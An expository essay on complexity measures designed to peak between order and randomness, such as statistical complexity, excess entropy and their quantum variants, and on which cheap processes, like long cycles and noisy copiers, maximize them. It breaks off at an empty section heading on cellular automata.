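# Complexity measures that peak between order and randomness, and what maximizes them

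## Order, noise and the aim of a measure that peaks between them

A complexity measure is a rule that gives an object a number according to how complex it is. Physicists, computer scientists and biologists have proposed many such rules since the 1960s, using different definitions of complexity. One family of measures, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, is designed to give low numbers both to anything perfectly ordered, such as a crystal, and to anything perfectly random, such as a gas or a run of coin tosses. The high numbers should go to something in between, where the designers expected to find organisms, brains and written texts.

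The two extremes, order and randomness, are fairly well understood, but it is much less clear which objects score highest. Designing a measure to peak between the extremes does not guarantee that the highest-scoring object resembles an organism or a text.

### Strings, distributions and processes

The measures apply to strings, probability distributions and processes. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, such as 0110100. A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as each face of a loaded die. A process is a source that emits symbols without end, where the probabilities for the next symbol may depend on the earlier ones. *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield, 2008) defines a process as the probability distribution over all the sequences that a system can generate.

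To apply probabilities to a single string, one must first decide which class of strings it belongs to. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (Grassberger, 2012), a survey that dates from lectures given in 1989, gives the digits of π and one person's DNA as examples of objects that it makes little sense to treat as random draws from a class. In a picture of random dots, the exact positions of the dots don't matter, so it is more natural to describe the class of all such pictures, which is trivial because the class has no features. Physicists mostly work with classes and computer scientists mostly with individual strings, which accounts for some of the disagreement between their measures.

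### Three measures of randomness

*Shannon entropy* belongs to a distribution. An outcome of probability $p$ carries a surprise of $-\log_2 p$ bits, and the entropy is the average surprise:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Each side of a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, so the entropy is 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprise of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits, so the entropy, their weighted average, is 0.47 bits. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. With $N$ outcomes, it reaches its maximum, $\log_2 N$, when all are equally likely.

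The *entropy rate* of a process is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains when all the earlier ones are known. It is the limit of $H(L)/L$ as $L$ grows, where $H(L)$ is the entropy of blocks of $L$ symbols. For example, a binary process that repeats its last symbol with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1 produces zeros and ones equally often in the long run, so a single symbol has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the previous symbol is known, the next is only as uncertain as the toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, so the entropy rate is 0.47 bits per symbol.

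The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a single string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string and then stops. The definition doesn't use probabilities. *Quantitative Complexity Measures* (Shalizi, 2010) gives the example of a string of ten thousand zeros. The program must contain the symbol to print, the number of repetitions and printing instructions of fixed length $c$, so the complexity is at most $1 + \log_2 10{,}000 + c$, or about $14 + c$ bits. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, since a program in one language plus a translator will run in another.

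The three quantities compare as follows for some simple binary sources:

| Source | Entropy of one symbol (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Kolmogorov complexity of a typical string of 10,000 symbols (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | at most about 14, plus a constant |
| Strict alternation, 0101... | 1 | 0 | at most about 14, plus a constant |
| Repeats the last symbol nine times in ten | 1 | 0.47 | about 4,700 |
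| Fair coin tosses | 1 | 1 | about 10,000 |

Coin tosses score highest in every column, though they tie for first in the single-symbol column. A fair coin has the maximum entropy for a distribution over two outcomes. Independent fair tosses also have the maximum entropy rate for a binary process, because any bias or dependence on the past would make the next symbol easier to guess. For strings, the reason is a counting argument that Shalizi also gives. There are $2^{100}$ strings of 100 bits but at most $2^{50}$ programs of 50 bits, so these programs can produce at most one in $2^{50}$ of the strings, or roughly one in a quadrillion. A run of a hundred fair tosses will therefore almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself.

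*Between order and chaos* (Crutchfield, 2011) explains this agreement. For almost every sequence from a stationary process (one whose statistics do not change over time), the Kolmogorov complexity per symbol tends to the entropy rate. The shortest program has to reproduce every random bit, and in a noisy string these bits take up most of the program. Crutchfield concludes that Kolmogorov complexity measures randomness and provides little information about structure.

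A second drawback of Kolmogorov complexity, which matters for several measures built on it, is that no algorithm can compute it for every string. In practice, people use a compression program instead. Dehghani (2025), in *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure*, lists the Lempel–Ziv method and the file compressor gzip among the usual substitutes. These methods detect repeated blocks and miss other kinds of regularity. The digits of π are the standard example. A short program can print any number of them, so their Kolmogorov complexity per digit is practically zero. Yet no known statistical test can distinguish them from coin tosses, and Grassberger notes that they appear fully random by the Lempel–Ziv estimate.

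### The two boundary conditions

Grassberger's survey has a figure with three patterns, one regular, one intermediate and one random. Grassberger reports that almost nobody calls the regular pattern complex. Some people hesitate over which of the other two is more complex, but they usually drop the random one when they learn that a random number generator made it. Grassberger's earlier talk, *How to measure self-generated complexity* (1986), had already proposed quantities that are small for both completely ordered and completely random patterns, and had contrasted them with Kolmogorov complexity on this point.

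The usual illustration of these two boundary conditions, low complexity for perfect order and for pure randomness, is the comparison of a crystal and a gas in *A Statistical Measure of Complexity* (López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet, 1995). In a perfect crystal, one arrangement of the atoms has nearly all the probability, and a few distances and symmetries are enough to describe it. In an isolated ideal gas, every accessible state is equally likely, so the entropy is at its maximum. López-Ruiz and colleagues argue that both should have no complexity because physicists use them as elementary models. Neither entropy nor distance from the uniform distribution meets both conditions on its own, because entropy is highest for the gas and distance from uniform is highest for the crystal.

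The gas counts as simple only because nobody wants an enormous list of the position and speed of every molecule. As Crutchfield points out, temperature, pressure and volume are usually the better description. The condition at the random end therefore depends on a prior decision about which details to ignore, and so does the result for anything in the middle. López-Ruiz and colleagues make the same point with a computer chip, which is a tangle of components under the microscope and a black box with a row of pins to the naked eye.

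Perfect order is harder to define than the example of a crystal suggests. In their 1998 critique, *Measures of Statistical Complexity*, Feldman and Crutchfield object to defining it as an entropy rate of zero, because that only means perfect predictability. A sequence that repeats every 1,729 symbols has an entropy rate of zero, just like a constant one, but takes more memory to produce. Some measures give zero to every periodic sequence, while others give zero only to the constant one. Grassberger's 1986 quantities can even be infinite for patterns with no randomness. If perfect order requires more than a zero entropy rate, a measure can satisfy the boundary conditions and still peak at zero entropy rate, at the edge of the scale rather than in the middle.

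### Why the conditions do not pick out one measure

Any function that is zero at both ends satisfies the conditions, so there are infinitely many candidates. For a binary process, the entropy rate $h$ runs from 0 to 1, and both $h(1-h)$ and $h^2(1-h)$ are zero at the two ends. A process with $h = 0.4$ is more orderly than one with $h = 0.7$, and it scores higher under the first formula (0.24 against 0.21) but lower under the second (0.096 against 0.147). Both formulas depend only on $h$, so each gives the same score to all processes with the same entropy rate, however much their structure differs.

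Feldman and Crutchfield add that physics had plenty of suitable functions before anyone looked for a complexity measure. Magnetic susceptibility, for instance, vanishes at very low and very high temperatures in systems without a critical point at zero temperature. If meeting the boundary conditions were enough, they argue, there would be little reason to invent a new statistic. They also ask for a clear statement of what the statistic measures and a question that it helps to answer.

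The conditions have nonetheless remained in use. Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield found in 2008 that several authors treated them as the only constraints on a definition, and Mendes, Picoli and Curado (2026), in *Statistical complexity from fluctuations in the information content*, still call them "widely accepted criteria". That paper also shows that measures meeting the conditions can give opposite results. Its measure is the variance of the surprise, $-\ln p$, across outcomes, which is zero when one outcome is certain and when all are equally likely. Mendes and colleagues compared it with three older measures that also vanish at both ends, using the logistic map, a one-line formula that produces regular or chaotic sequences of numbers depending on a single parameter. In one range of settings, where the chaos gives way to a cycle of three values, the new measure has a pronounced minimum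 and all three older measures have maxima.

Mendes and colleagues sorted the numbers into 120 bins, so a cycle of three values puts a third of the probability into each of three bins. Every outcome that occurs is equally surprising, so the variance is zero. The older measures give the cycle a positive value because its entropy is 23 percent of the maximum, well away from both ends. The four measures therefore give opposite answers about this cycle, even though they all satisfy the boundary conditions.

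One response, taken by Wiesner and Ladyman (2020) in *Measuring complexity*, is to regard complexity as a collection of features, each of which needs its own measure. Another is to stop treating complexity as a function of randomness. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, describe a process by its position on two perpendicular axes, structure and randomness. Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield plotted many families of systems on such axes and found no universal curve, which also undercuts the popular claim that complexity always peaks at an "edge of chaos".

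### A measure and a maximand

People can use a complexity measure in two ways. They can apply it to existing objects, such as heartbeats, genomes or magnets at various temperatures, and see how its value varies. Or they can choose or build objects to make the value high. In the second use, the measure is a maximand, the quantity to be maximized.

A measure can work well for comparing existing objects but badly as a target to maximize. Of two novels of equal length, the one with the larger compressed file probably has the more varied prose. Compressed size can be a rough sign of variety here because nobody chose the novels' text for its compressed size. But someone who wanted the largest compressed file for a given length would do best to type at random. A search for high scores will find whatever scores well, including things the measure's designer never considered.

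Feldman and Crutchfield made a similar distinction in physics. Other physicists had worked out which distribution maximizes the López-Ruiz measure, but Feldman and Crutchfield preferred to study how a measure changes with temperature or coupling strength, as physicists normally do with quantities like specific heat. That seems right for physics. However, some authors propose that complexity is valuable in itself and that people ought to increase it. On that view, the highest-scoring object shows what everyone should be working towards, so it matters a great deal what that object is.

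Four questions therefore apply to each measure:

- What scores highest, given a limit on size or resources? This object is the optimum.
- How short is its description? An optimum that a few lines can specify is cheap in one sense.
- How much work does it take to make? An optimum can have a short description and still need a very long computation, so this is a separate sense of cheapness.
- Can someone raise the practical estimate without adding the structure that the measure was meant to detect? If so, the measure is gameable.

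The variance of surprise is a convenient test case, and it has merits as a measure of found objects. Mendes and colleagues show that for a system in thermal equilibrium it equals the heat capacity up to a constant. They also show that in the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of small magnets that tend to align with their neighbours, it peaks exactly at the temperature where large-scale alignment breaks down.

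Mendes and colleagues find what maximizes the score within a family of distributions over 1,000 outcomes, where one outcome has probability $p$ and the rest are equally likely. The score peaks at 12.9, when $p = 0.634$. This distribution produces one fixed outcome about 63 percent of the time and uniform noise otherwise. Two numbers specify it, and a biased coin with a random number generator can produce it. The score estimated from data is just as easy to raise. A long record of pure noise scores close to zero, but overwriting about 63 percent of its entries, chosen at random, with a single value raises the score to about 12.9.

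## Statistical complexity and the cheap processes that maximize it

In 1986 Grassberger proposed measuring a process's complexity by the least information about its past needed to predict it as well as possible. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young turned this into a working procedure in 1989 and called the measure *statistical complexity*. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, a survey of the field, explains that the measure is appealing because it can give more interesting processes higher scores than coin tosses or short cycles. Predicting coin tosses requires no information about the past, and predicting a short cycle requires only the current position in the cycle. The highest scores, however, go to long cycles and to a simple kind of noisy repetition.

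### Building an epsilon-machine

A predictor needs separate memory states for two pasts only if the pasts lead to different predictions. For example, a source might toss a fair coin for each symbol, except that it always emits a 0 after a 1.

1. *Group the pasts.* After a 0, the next symbol is a fair toss. After a 1, it is certainly 0. Earlier symbols make no difference, so there are two groups: A, the pasts that end in 0, and B, the pasts that end in 1. These groups are the *causal states*.
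2. *Find the transitions.* From A, the source emits 0 half the time and stays in A, and emits 1 half the time and moves to B. From B, it always emits 0 and moves to A. The causal states and these transitions together form the *epsilon-machine*.
3. *Find how often the process is in each state.* Half of all visits to A lead to B, and every visit to B leads straight back, so A is twice as common as B. The probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.
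4. *Take the entropy of these probabilities.* It is 0.92 bits, which is the statistical complexity.

In general, if causal state $i$ has long-run probability $\pi_i$, the statistical complexity is

$$C_\mu = -\sum_i \pi_i \log_2 \pi_i$$

A constant sequence has one possible past and so one causal state, which gives a statistical complexity of 0 bits. A fair coin has infinitely many possible pasts, but they all lead to the same prediction, so it also has one causal state and 0 bits. The alternating sequence 0101... has two causal states, "last symbol 0" and "last symbol 1", each with probability 1/2, so its statistical complexity is 1 bit.

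*Computational Mechanics* proves that no other set of states predicts as well as the causal states with less memory. Grouping pasts from different causal states would make the predictions less accurate. Any other set that predicts equally well can therefore only split causal states into smaller groups, and splitting never lowers the entropy. Anyone can add superfluous states to a model without changing its output, so a score that depended on the model could grow without limit. Adding such states doesn't change the statistical complexity, which can be raised only by changing the process itself.

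### Excess entropy

A related measure, *excess entropy*, is the average amount by which learning a process's whole past reduces uncertainty about its whole future. Feldman and colleagues describe it as the cost of amnesia. An observer who has watched the alternating sequence can predict every symbol. If the observer forgets the past symbols, the next one carries 1 bit of surprise and the rest are predictable again, so the excess entropy is 1 bit.

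Excess entropy is never larger than statistical complexity and is often smaller. In the source that never emits two 1s in a row, a predictor has to store the last symbol, which takes 0.92 bits on average. That symbol can't always be recovered from the future, because a 0 can follow either a 0 or a 1. The past and the future therefore share only 0.25 bits, which is the excess entropy. *How much randomness in a quantum process can be explained using memory?* (2026) calls excess entropy the apparent memory of a process and statistical complexity its stored memory.

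*Computational Mechanics* gives a formula for the gap that applies when the last $R$ symbols are exactly what a predictor needs, so that each possible block of $R$ symbols is its own causal state:

$$C_\mu = E + R\,h$$

Here $E$ is the excess entropy and $h$ the entropy rate. For the same source, $R = 1$ and $h = 0.67$, and $0.25 + 0.67 = 0.92$. The two measures agree for any perfectly periodic process, because its entropy rate is zero. Researchers can estimate excess entropy from the frequencies of blocks of symbols, without reconstructing the causal states. Some have also had robots maximize it, under the name predictive information.

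### Long cycles

Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, so a process with $n$ causal states has at most $\log_2 n$ bits of statistical complexity. *Quantum-Enhanced Inference of Conditional Future Probabilities with Reduced Memory Cost* (2026) lists this upper bound as a separate measure called topological complexity, the number of bits needed to give every causal state its own label.

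Wiesner and Ladyman point out that a perfect cycle of period $n$ has the maximum statistical complexity for $n$ causal states. Each position in the cycle is a causal state, because each leads to a different future, and the process spends equal time in all of them.

Suppose a sequence repeats a single 1 followed by 1,023 zeros forever. The next symbol is almost always zero, but a perfect predictor has to track how many zeros have passed since the last 1. There are 1,024 possible counts, all equally likely at a random moment, so the statistical complexity and the excess entropy are both $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits. A two-line program can produce the sequence with almost no work per symbol, so this optimum requires neither a long program nor much computation.

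The contents of the cycle don't affect the score. The first 128 characters of *Hamlet*, stored at eight bits each, also make a cycle of 1,024 bits. Repeated forever, they score 10 bits, the same as the cycle with a single 1 and the rest zeros.

The score grows with the logarithm of the period, so each additional bit requires a cycle twice as long. A score of 20 bits requires a period of about a million, and 100 bits requires about $10^{30}$. At a billion symbols a second, a source with the longer period would need some 40 trillion years to complete one cycle. Such a source is easy to build with a 100-digit binary counter, but nobody could confirm its score by watching the output.

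Wiesner and Ladyman conclude that statistical complexity rises steadily with order, and that inserting random bits into an ordered string lowers it. They argue that random deviations will generally make some causal states more common than others. This is often true, but not always. Feldman and colleagues surveyed nearly all of the 36,662 distinct binary epsilon-machines with up to five states in which every random choice is a fair coin toss. The highest excess entropy was $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. The plain cycle of period five reaches it, and so do five-step cycles in which some steps emit a random bit, including one that does so at three of its five steps. The state of that cycle still advances by one place at each step, so all five states remain equally common.

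### Repetition with errors: a derivation

Noise can also raise the score greatly, as an example derived from the definitions above shows. Suppose a source copies the bit it emitted $L$ steps earlier, but has a 1 percent chance at each step of emitting the opposite bit instead.

- *Causal states.* Each of the last $L$ bits is the best guess for the bit that will come $L$ steps after it, so a perfect predictor has to store all of them. Earlier bits add nothing. Every possible block of $L$ bits is therefore a separate causal state, and there are $2^L$ of them.
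- *Probabilities.* Errors turn zeros into ones as readily as ones into zeros, and they strike each position independently. In the long run all $2^L$ blocks are equally likely, so the statistical complexity is exactly $L$ bits.
- *Excess entropy.* The only uncertainty about the next symbol is whether it will be an error, which makes the entropy rate 0.081 bits. The formula above, with $R = L$, gives $E = L - 0.081L$, or about $0.92L$.

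With $L = 1{,}000$, the source has a statistical complexity of 1,000 bits and an excess entropy of 919 bits. A plain cycle would need a period of $2^{1000}$ to have the same statistical complexity. The noisy source needs only a loop of 1,000 memory cells and a random number generator, and its delay and error rate specify it completely.

Without errors, a source that started with a fixed block of 1,000 bits and kept copying it would be an ordinary cycle, with a score of at most 10 bits. Errors raise the score to 1,000 bits because they gradually carry the memory through every possible block. The blocks have no meaning or internal structure, since in the long run each one is as random as a run of coin tosses.

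The noisy copier has the highest statistical complexity possible for a binary source in which only the last $L$ symbols matter for prediction. Such a source has at most $2^L$ causal states, and so at most $L$ bits of statistical complexity. Feldman and colleagues also give an upper limit of $L(1-h)$ on the excess entropy of such a source, which the noisy copier reaches.

The derivation of the causal states used the error rate only to establish that copying is better than guessing. If the source makes errors 49 percent of the time, the last 1,000 bits still give a slight advantage in predicting the next 1,000, so the statistical complexity is still 1,000 bits. But the output is almost pure noise. Symbols 1,000 steps apart agree 51 percent of the time instead of 50, and an observer who knew to compare symbols at that distance would need about 10,000 comparisons for the difference to reach two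 standard errors. The excess entropy falls to 0.29 bits, which describes much better how little the past helps predict the future.

| Source | Causal states | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Statistical complexity (bits) | Excess entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin, but never two 1s in a row | 2 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
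| One 1 and 1,023 zeros, repeated | 1,024 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Copy from 1,000 steps back, 1% errors | $2^{1000}$ | 0.08 | 1,000 | 919 |
| Copy from 1,000 steps back, 49% errors | $2^{1000}$ | 0.9997 | 1,000 | 0.29 |

Almost random processes do not maximize excess entropy, but copying with few errors scores very high on it. The scores have no upper limit as $L$ grows, and some processes have infinite statistical complexity.

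### The perturbed coin and quantum memory

The simplest version of the noisy copier, with $L = 1$, was already a known difficulty for statistical complexity. Tan, Terno and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Quantifying Complexity with Quantum Mechanics*, describe it as a coin in a box. At each step, someone shakes the box, which turns the coin over with probability $q$, and then records heads or tails. For any $q$ between 0 and 1 except one half, the last result helps to predict the next one, so there are two equally likely causal states and the score is 1 bit. At one half, the last result is useless for prediction, so the two states merge and the score drops to 0.

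A coin with $q = 0.4999$ is indistinguishable from a fair one in any ordinary experiment, yet it has the maximum statistical complexity for two states. Tan and colleagues object that probability estimates always have some error, so a tiny change in a probability shouldn't make a measure of structure jump by a whole bit. They also cite earlier work on the Ising model, a grid of small magnets, in which statistical complexity kept rising with temperature and fell to zero only at infinite temperature. In such cases the measure is zero for complete randomness, as required, but large for processes that are almost completely random.

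Their remedy is to let the predictor store its memory in a quantum system. An ordinary memory has to keep "heads" and "tails" fully distinct. Quantum states can overlap, so that no measurement can reliably tell them apart, and two causal states with similar futures can have similar quantum states. For the coin, the two stored states are

$$|S_0\rangle = \sqrt{1-q}\,|0\rangle + \sqrt{q}\,|1\rangle, \qquad |S_1\rangle = \sqrt{q}\,|0\rangle + \sqrt{1-q}\,|1\rangle$$

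Measuring the stored state gives the next result with the right probability, so the quantum model predicts as well as the epsilon-machine. The memory it needs is the von Neumann entropy, the quantum counterpart of Shannon entropy. Their formula gives 0.72 bits at $q = 0.1$, 0.08 bits at $q = 0.4$ and 0.0015 bits at $q = 0.49$, falling smoothly to zero at $q = 0.5$.

Tan and colleagues then applied both measures to a simulated cloud of quantum bits that starts in perfect order and becomes steadily more random. An observer repeatedly lets a probe interact with the cloud and records a string of zeros and ones. Statistical complexity rose right up to the edge of complete randomness, then dropped to zero. The quantum version peaked about a fifth of the way to full randomness and then declined gradually.

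The quantum measure is an improvement at the random end, but it doesn't always peak in the middle. For the coin in the box, the formula gives nearly 1 bit when the coin almost never turns over and 1 bit when it always does, so the highest values are right beside or at perfect order. The measure also doesn't solve the problem of the copier that makes few errors. That source amounts to 1,000 perturbed coins taking turns, so a quantum model can store each bit in the way just described. The memory needed falls from 1,000 bits to about 1.5 with 49 percent errors, but only to about 971 with 1 percent errors.

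Quantum models also complicate the meaning of the original score. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* calls statistical complexity an objective property of the process, independent of how anyone models it. That is true among classical models, but *Causal memory and structural complexity of correlated quantum sequences* (2026) notes that quantum models can sometimes reproduce the same process with substantially less memory. The least memory a process requires therefore depends on whether the memory can be quantum, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. In 2014 they had no proof that their quantum models were the smallest possible.

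### Earth and Jupiter

People rarely apply the measure to sources built to score well. Bartlett, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Planetary Complexity and Potential Agnostic Biosignatures using Epsilon Machines*, asked whether it could help find life on distant planets, each of which would appear through a telescope as a single point of light. They hypothesized that a planet with life would show more complex variations in brightness, whatever its chemistry.

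They began with a year of satellite images of Earth, taken about every two hours. They reduced each image to a single pixel in each of ten wavelengths, sorted the brightness values into 40 levels and used a program to reconstruct an epsilon-machine for each series. They also made simplified Earths by removing clouds or replacing the land and sea with a single type of surface. The complexity scores broadly matched expectations. Averaged over wavelengths, they were lowest for cloudless planets with one surface, higher for cloudless planets with several surfaces, higher still for cloudy planets and highest for the unaltered Earth. In this sample, the Shannon entropy of the brightness values, which measures how varied they are, rose along with the complexity.

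For Jupiter, Bartlett and colleagues used images that the Cassini spacecraft took over about 44 Earth days, or 107 Jupiter days. They cut and resampled the Earth data so that each series had 364 points covering 107 local days. They then compared the planets at the three wavelengths that were nearly the same in both data sets. Earth's average statistical complexity was about 50 percent higher than Jupiter's, a difference of roughly 1.25 bits, and its entropy was about 43 percent higher.

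This shows that the measure can rank real signals sensibly, but the link to life is weak, since it rests on one living planet and one presumably lifeless one. Clouds contributed most of Earth's score, and Bartlett and colleagues concede that the difference between the planets' scores may reflect Jupiter's faster rotation and more regular cloud bands rather than life. They add that the lower resolution of the Cassini images may have affected Jupiter's result, and that another sterile planet might score as high as Earth. Zip compression also ranked Earth above Jupiter at all three wavelengths, although it separated the simplified Earths less clearly.

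The reported differences imply average scores of about 2.5 bits for Jupiter and 3.75 for Earth. A lamp that repeats a fixed pattern of 16 flashes has a statistical complexity of up to 4 bits, so it could score higher than Earth.

The estimates behave differently from the exact measure when there is noise. Bartlett and colleagues added random noise to their data and found that the score declined slowly until the noise reached about 10 percent, and faster after that. A reconstruction program working from limited data has to merge states whose predictions look alike, so it would probably treat a copier with 49 percent errors as a coin. The amount of merging depends on a setting the analyst chooses. At high values, the program merged everything into one state with a score of zero, and at very low values it overfitted the noise and the scores fell again. It is therefore harder to raise practical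 estimates with near-random sources, but a cycle short enough to show up in the data can still raise them.

### Memory and worth

Defenders of statistical complexity can accept all these examples. Feldman and Crutchfield's example of a cycle with period 1,729 implied that long cycles should score higher. A classical device does have to store 1,000 bits to predict the noisy copier as accurately as possible, even if that gives only a 1 percent advantage over guessing. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) defines the measure as the minimum information required to reproduce a process. Wiesner and Ladyman likewise call it a measure of order and memory, and say its strength is detecting order in the presence of disorder.

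That defence seems sound, because the measure was meant to describe how a process stores information, not how good it is that the information exists. Okamoto (2019), in *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory*, criticizes it for a different omission. Okamoto argues that organized complexity has three aspects: how much computation an object requires, how long its description is and how its probabilities are distributed. Statistical complexity, in Okamoto's view, captures only the last. The noisy copier fits this criticism well, since it has a vast number of equally likely states but a tiny description, and it requires almost no computation.

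In *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, Crutchfield (2017), one of the inventors of statistical complexity, lists three questions about a process: how much of the past it stores, how it arranges that information, and how it uses the information to produce the future. Statistical complexity answers only the first. The epsilon-machine shows the arrangement, since its transitions spell out the text for the repeated *Hamlet* passage and a row of zeros for the lone 1. Maximizing statistical complexity alone gives no reason to prefer one process to the other.

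## Whether complexity peaks at the onset of chaos

Long cycles and noisy copiers have high statistical complexity, but they are artificial examples. The logistic map, the one-line formula that Mendes and colleagues used to compare measures, scores even higher, though it wasn't designed to. As its single parameter increases, its output changes from regular to chaotic, and exactly at the transition its statistical complexity is infinite. This is the best evidence for the popular claim that complexity peaks at the "edge of chaos".

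### Period doubling

The logistic map takes a number between 0 and 1 and computes the next one:

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1-x_n)$$

When the parameter $r$ is between 1 and 3, the numbers settle on a single value. Just above 3, they alternate between two values. The cycle grows to four values at about $r = 3.45$ and to eight at about 3.54. It keeps doubling after smaller and smaller increases in $r$ until about $r = 3.57$, where chaos begins. At many higher values of $r$, two almost equal starting numbers soon lead to unrelated sequences.

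Feldman and colleagues turn the numbers into symbols by writing 1 for a number above one half and 0 for any other. At $r = 3.5$, the numbers cycle through 0.875, 0.383, 0.827 and 0.501, so the symbols are 1011, repeated forever. The period of the symbols doubles at a slightly higher $r$ than the period of the numbers. At $r = 3.2$, for example, the numbers alternate between 0.80 and 0.51, but both are written as 1.

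A cycle of period $p$ has $\log_2 p$ bits of both statistical complexity and excess entropy, so a symbol cycle of period $2^k$ has $k$ bits. Feldman and colleagues' plot of excess entropy against $r$ is a staircase that rises one bit at each doubling. Excess entropy grows without limit as the doublings continue, while the entropy rate stays at zero because every cycle is perfectly predictable.

Crutchfield and Young showed in 1989 that statistical complexity, like Grassberger's 1986 quantities, can be infinite without any randomness, as it is at the point where the doublings accumulate. They also found that the kind of grammar that describes the symbols changes abruptly there, as Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber recount in *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*. A machine with finitely many states can produce any of the cycles but not the sequence at the accumulation point.

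The score also rises without limit on the approach from the chaotic side. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with the tent map, a similar formula made of two straight lines. At certain settings, its output goes through a cycle of $2^n$ steps in which one step emits a random bit and the others are fixed. The entropy rate is then $h = 2^{-n}$ and the excess entropy is $n$ bits, which gives

$$E = -\log_2 h$$

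When the system produces one random bit every 1,024 steps, its excess entropy is 10 bits, and when it produces one every million steps, its excess entropy is about 20 bits. The peak therefore lies between order and chaos when excess entropy is plotted against the parameter, but at the lowest end of the range, an entropy rate of zero, when it is plotted against randomness.

### A one-line rule for the infinite sequence

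A simple substitution produces the same symbols as the logistic map. Start with 1, then repeatedly replace every 1 with 10 and every 0 with 11:

$$1 \;\to\; 10 \;\to\; 1011 \;\to\; 10111010 \;\to\; \dots$$

After $k$ rounds the block has $2^k$ symbols, and repeating it gives the map's symbol cycle of period $2^k$. Infinitely many rounds give the sequence at the accumulation point, which has infinite statistical complexity.

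An even quicker way to find any one symbol is to count how many times 2 divides its position. The symbol is 1 if the count is even and 0 if it is odd. For example, position 12 is $2 \times 2 \times 3$, so the count is two and the symbol is 1. A 30-bit counter is enough to write the first billion symbols. This optimum therefore has a short description and takes little work to generate.

The rule also explains why the score is infinite. Every odd position holds a 1, so a predictor that stores only whether the position is odd or even can predict half the symbols with certainty. Storing the position within a block of 1,024 symbols takes 10 bits and leaves only one symbol in 1,024 uncertain. All memory beyond those 10 bits serves only to predict the remaining uncertain symbols.

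### Noise and finite precision

The score cannot diverge on a real device. A computer that stores each number in 64 bits can represent at most $2^{64}$ different numbers. Each number determines the next, so the sequence must eventually repeat with a period of at most $2^{64}$, which limits its score to 64 bits. As with other long cycles, an observer can measure even less, at most about 20 bits from a record of a million symbols.

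Noise has a similar effect because each doubling splits the values into closer pairs. At $r = 3.5$ the two closest of the four values are 0.048 apart. At $r = 3.55$ there are eight values, and the two closest are 0.006 apart. Noise much larger than these gaps makes the values in each pair indistinguishable.

Noise puts an upper limit on excess entropy. Suppose the numbers range over an interval of length 1, and each step adds a random error spread evenly over a width of 0.001. Each number then carries at most $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits, of information about the one before it. All the information the past gives about the future passes through that step, so the excess entropy is also at most about 10 bits. Making the noise a thousand times smaller raises the limit by only another 10 bits.

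This limit doesn't apply to statistical complexity. Noise can even make it infinite.

### Small models with infinite scores

A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves at random among a few internal states and emits a symbol at each move. Observers see the symbols but not the states. In some models, the current state and the emitted symbol always determine the next state, so an observer who learns the state can keep track of it from then on. In most models, they don't determine it, and the observer can only assign a probability to each state.

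Each new symbol changes these probabilities. If $\eta$ is the list of current probabilities, the updated list after symbol $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\, \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $T^{(x)}$ is a matrix of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting $x$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Different lists usually give different predictions, so they are different causal states.

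Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, show that the number of such lists is generically uncountably infinite, even for models with two or three internal states. Statistical complexity is then infinite. For three-state models, each list is a point in a triangle, and the points often form intricate fractals. These fractals differ greatly from one model to another, although statistical complexity is infinite for all of the models.

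To tell them apart, Jurgens and Crutchfield use a *statistical complexity dimension*. They divide the triangle into small cells and take the entropy of which cell the observer's current list falls in. This entropy is finite but grows as the cells shrink, and the dimension is the number of bits the entropy gains each time the cells' width halves. The dimension is zero for a process with finitely many causal states and at most $N-1$ for a model with $N$ internal states.

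The dimension describes these fractals well, but like the original score, it can be high for processes that are almost random. Jurgens and Crutchfield give the example of a family of three-state models that emit three symbols. At one setting, every symbol has probability 1/3 whatever the state, so the output is equivalent to rolls of a fair three-sided die, with a single causal state and zero complexity. Even the slightest change to that setting generally produces uncountably many causal states, and the dimension can be close to 2, the maximum for three states. The original score jumped from 0 bits to 1 for the perturbed coin, and it can jump from 0 to infinity for this die. Jurgens and Crutchfield recommend also looking at how much of the triangle the points cover, which is very little near the fair die.

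Excess entropy separates these cases better. In a hidden Markov model, past and future outputs are related only through the current internal state, so a model with $N$ states has at most $\log_2 N$ bits of excess entropy. A three-state model has at most 1.58 bits, while the sequence at the accumulation point has infinite excess entropy.

An infinite estimate can also be wrong. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe a two-state model that outputs fair coin tosses, yet its observer goes through infinitely many lists of probabilities. All the lists give the same prediction, so the true complexity is zero. They call such cases rare and give a simple check for them, but a program without that check would estimate the complexity as infinite.

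Infinite statistical complexity can still be a meaningful description. Jurgens and Crutchfield connect it with earthquakes, cascading power failures and the semantics of natural language, where perfect prediction may need unlimited memory. But it is close to useless as a quantity to maximize, because one small hidden Markov model can already reach it and even a rainforest could not score higher. Maximizing the dimension instead would leave room for improvement, but only by moving to models with more internal states, and those can still be nearly random.

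### Cellular automata and Langton's parameter

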